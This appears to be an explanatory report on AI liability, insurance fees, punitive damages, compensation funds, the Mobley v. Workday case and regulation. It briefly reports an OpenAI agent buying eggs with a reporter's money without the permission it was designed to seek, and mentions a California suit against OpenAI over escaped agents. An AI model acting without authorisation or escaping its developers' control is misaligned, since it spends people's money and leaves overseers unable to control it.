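Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure developers against losses no private insurer could bear and charge them a fee for each large training run. If experts thought a run had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a trillion dollars of harm, a fee that matched the expected harm would be $1 billion.

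The government would estimate the risk by regularly surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, it would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee. The fees would help pay for safety research.

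Trout criticises the government's old nuclear fees because they depended on a plant's power output, which gave operators no reason to run it more safely. But the proposed AI fee would depend on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Unless the government also measured each developer's precautions, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one that trained a model of the same size. The survey would pool expert opinion but would not supply the accident data that insurers lack. If a disaster destroyed the government too, it could not pay claims, so for such disasters the fee would be a tax and not insurance.

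### Punitive damages for near-misses

Gabriel Weil proposes using smaller accidents to make developers pay for the risk of larger ones. If an accident could have become an uninsurable disaster, the jury would add *punitive damages*, which go beyond the victim's loss. Suppose a model causes $1 million of harm, and the jury thinks there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would have caused $1 trillion instead. The punitive damages would be $100 million. The developer would pay while it still had money, and would have a reason to reduce the risk before a larger disaster happened.

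In a paper on uninsurable risks, Trout objects that courts have never used punitive damages this way and that doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 100 times the compensation. Estimates of the chance could also vary enormously, and a jury that put it at 1 in 1,000 would add $1 billion in punitive damages. Trout suspects that developers would respond by hiring better lawyers rather than making safer models.

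The rule would also depend on chance, since a disaster stopped in time might leave no injured person who could sue. And it would make developers harder to insure. Trout and colleagues note that limiting or barring punitive damages is one way to make a risk more insurable, so a legislature might have to choose between this rule and compulsory insurance.

### Funds for agents' mistakes

Agents also cause small losses, for which people need a cheap remedy more than a large insurer. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) suggests no-fault compensation as one option, alongside ordinary liability and immunity for developers that accept outside audits. His examples include an experimental OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without asking, although OpenAI had designed it to get permission first.

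In another of Haykel's examples, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. He won in a Canadian small claims tribunal in 2024. His loss was about C$650, so a cheap tribunal can sometimes take the place of a compensation fund. But Moffatt had a clear written answer and an airline to sue. Someone whose AI agent made a bad purchase through several companies' systems might have neither.

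A fund could pay people whose losses are too small to sue over, without requiring proof that anyone was careless. The American vaccine programme works this way. The fund's rules would have to define the injury in advance, which is easy for an unauthorised payment but hard for bad advice. Trout thinks funds with a flat charge, such as the American tax on each barrel of oil, do nothing to encourage care and make sense only alongside strict regulation. An AI fund could reduce this problem by charging each developer according to the claims arising from its products, as workers' compensation insurers do with employers. This method suits small, frequent losses, because a developer with millions of users would soon have enough claims on record to base a charge on.

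### Automated scams

Suppose a criminal uses AI agents to steal $40 each from 500,000 people, a total of $20 million. A class action could pool their claims, but the lawyers would still need to find the criminal or prove which model he used.

One answer is to make the companies that handle the money cover the loss. Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a fraudster a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The victim does not need to identify the fraudster or know whether AI was involved. But firms may deduct up to £100 from each claim, so someone who loses £30 can still get nothing.

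### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. He sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. Workday was not the employer, but in July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let his case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. He had alleged that employers used the software to reject candidates, which they traditionally do themselves.

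In May 2025 Lin gave the age discrimination claim preliminary approval as a *collective action*, a group suit that people must choose to join. It was open to people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and been denied a recommendation. Workday said employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period. Lin rejected the group's size as a reason not to notify its members of the case. In July 2025 she included applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, an AI tool Workday had bought. Neither order decided whether the software discriminates, and the court can still break up the group after looking at the evidence.

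A group claim matters here because rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected. Suppose 1,000 older people apply for similar jobs. Employers would hire 100 of them using fair software but hire only 60 using biased software. Of the 940 rejected, 40 lost a job because of the bias, so each rejected applicant has about a 4 percent chance of being one of the 40. No applicant could prove individually that they lost a job to bias, but the difference in hiring rates could show discrimination against the group.

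If each lost job was worth $50,000, the total loss was $2 million, or about $2,100 for each of the 940. American courts have sometimes divided lost pay this way when they could not tell whom an employer would have chosen. Most of the people paid would not have lost a job, but, as in the DES cases, the company would pay for roughly the harm it caused.

Private suits may matter more because President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to rules against practices that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate. Colorado's new AI law does not replace that protection for individuals, since it gives them no new right to sue.

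### Harms with no claimant

Some losses would have no claimant even if every developer could pay and suing were free. One is the risk of a future disaster. According to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers doubt that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe, even though AI executives warn of one. A person who is at risk but not yet harmed would probably lack standing, as most of the customers in *TransUnion* did.

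Another such harm is the economic damage that spreads from a disaster. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, including $56 billion for lost lives and property. Most of the rest came from frightened people travelling and spending less. A hotel a thousand miles away with empty rooms suffered a real loss, but courts seldom allow claims for purely financial harm of this kind.

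AI fakes can also make people doubt genuine recordings, so people caught on tape can dismiss the evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the "liar's dividend". Voters are harmed when that works, but no voter has a loss that a court could measure. A government that could show an interference with a public right could try a public nuisance claim, as California has against OpenAI over its escaped agents. If advanced AI caused human extinction, as some researchers fear it might, nobody would be left to sue.

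### Suits compared with rules set in advance

Rules set in advance can address harms that no one sues over, because they apply before anyone is hurt. They may also be needed because liability can discourage developers from looking for danger. Suppose a model will cause $100 million of harm, and its victims have a 10 percent chance of proving the cause. The developer expects to pay $10 million. Testing the model would let it find the flaw and prevent half the harm, but the test records would raise the victims' chance to 60 percent. The developer would then expect to pay 60 percent of $50 million, or $30 million, three times as much as without testing.

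A court might accept the testing as evidence of reasonable care, which would reduce that cost. But the records are also evidence that the developer knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability would not solve the problem, because evidence of bad conduct would still raise awards. Trout and colleagues report a similar pattern in cyber insurance, where companies hide the findings of investigations so that claimants can't use them.

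Lawsuits can also reveal dangers. The *Raine* suit made allegations about OpenAI's safety testing public, and Ramakrishnan cites research crediting private suits with helping to prompt car recalls. But lawsuits usually reveal dangers after someone has been hurt, and they may settle before trial.

Legislatures could change the incentive by making developers liable for extra damages if they failed to investigate and disclose a harm, or did not hire independent evaluators. Ramakrishnan also suggests making directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had skipped outside checks, which would help when the company was bankrupt. He thinks these ideas are worth exploring but doubts they would be enough.

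In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought such capabilities were emerging, and wanted the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks under independent supervision. California and New York already require leading developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophic misuse.

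Weil places more weight on liability, and Ball doubts that an ordinary government regulator could keep up. He notes that legal thresholds based on the size of a model's initial training missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from later training. He would regulate companies instead of individual models, through competing private bodies that the government licenses. Trout and colleagues warn against giving companies blanket immunity in exchange for certification. Ball would shield companies from suits over misuse, so if a private body missed a danger, victims could lose their claim against the company best able to pay.

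Shavell's objection to regulation, that firms know their own risks better than officials do, is unusually strong for AI because most of the expertise is inside the companies. Independent testers often need developers' permission to examine their models, and Ramakrishnan notes that many of these testers used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them. A regulator would need its own experts and a legal right to inspect models, including those a company uses only internally.
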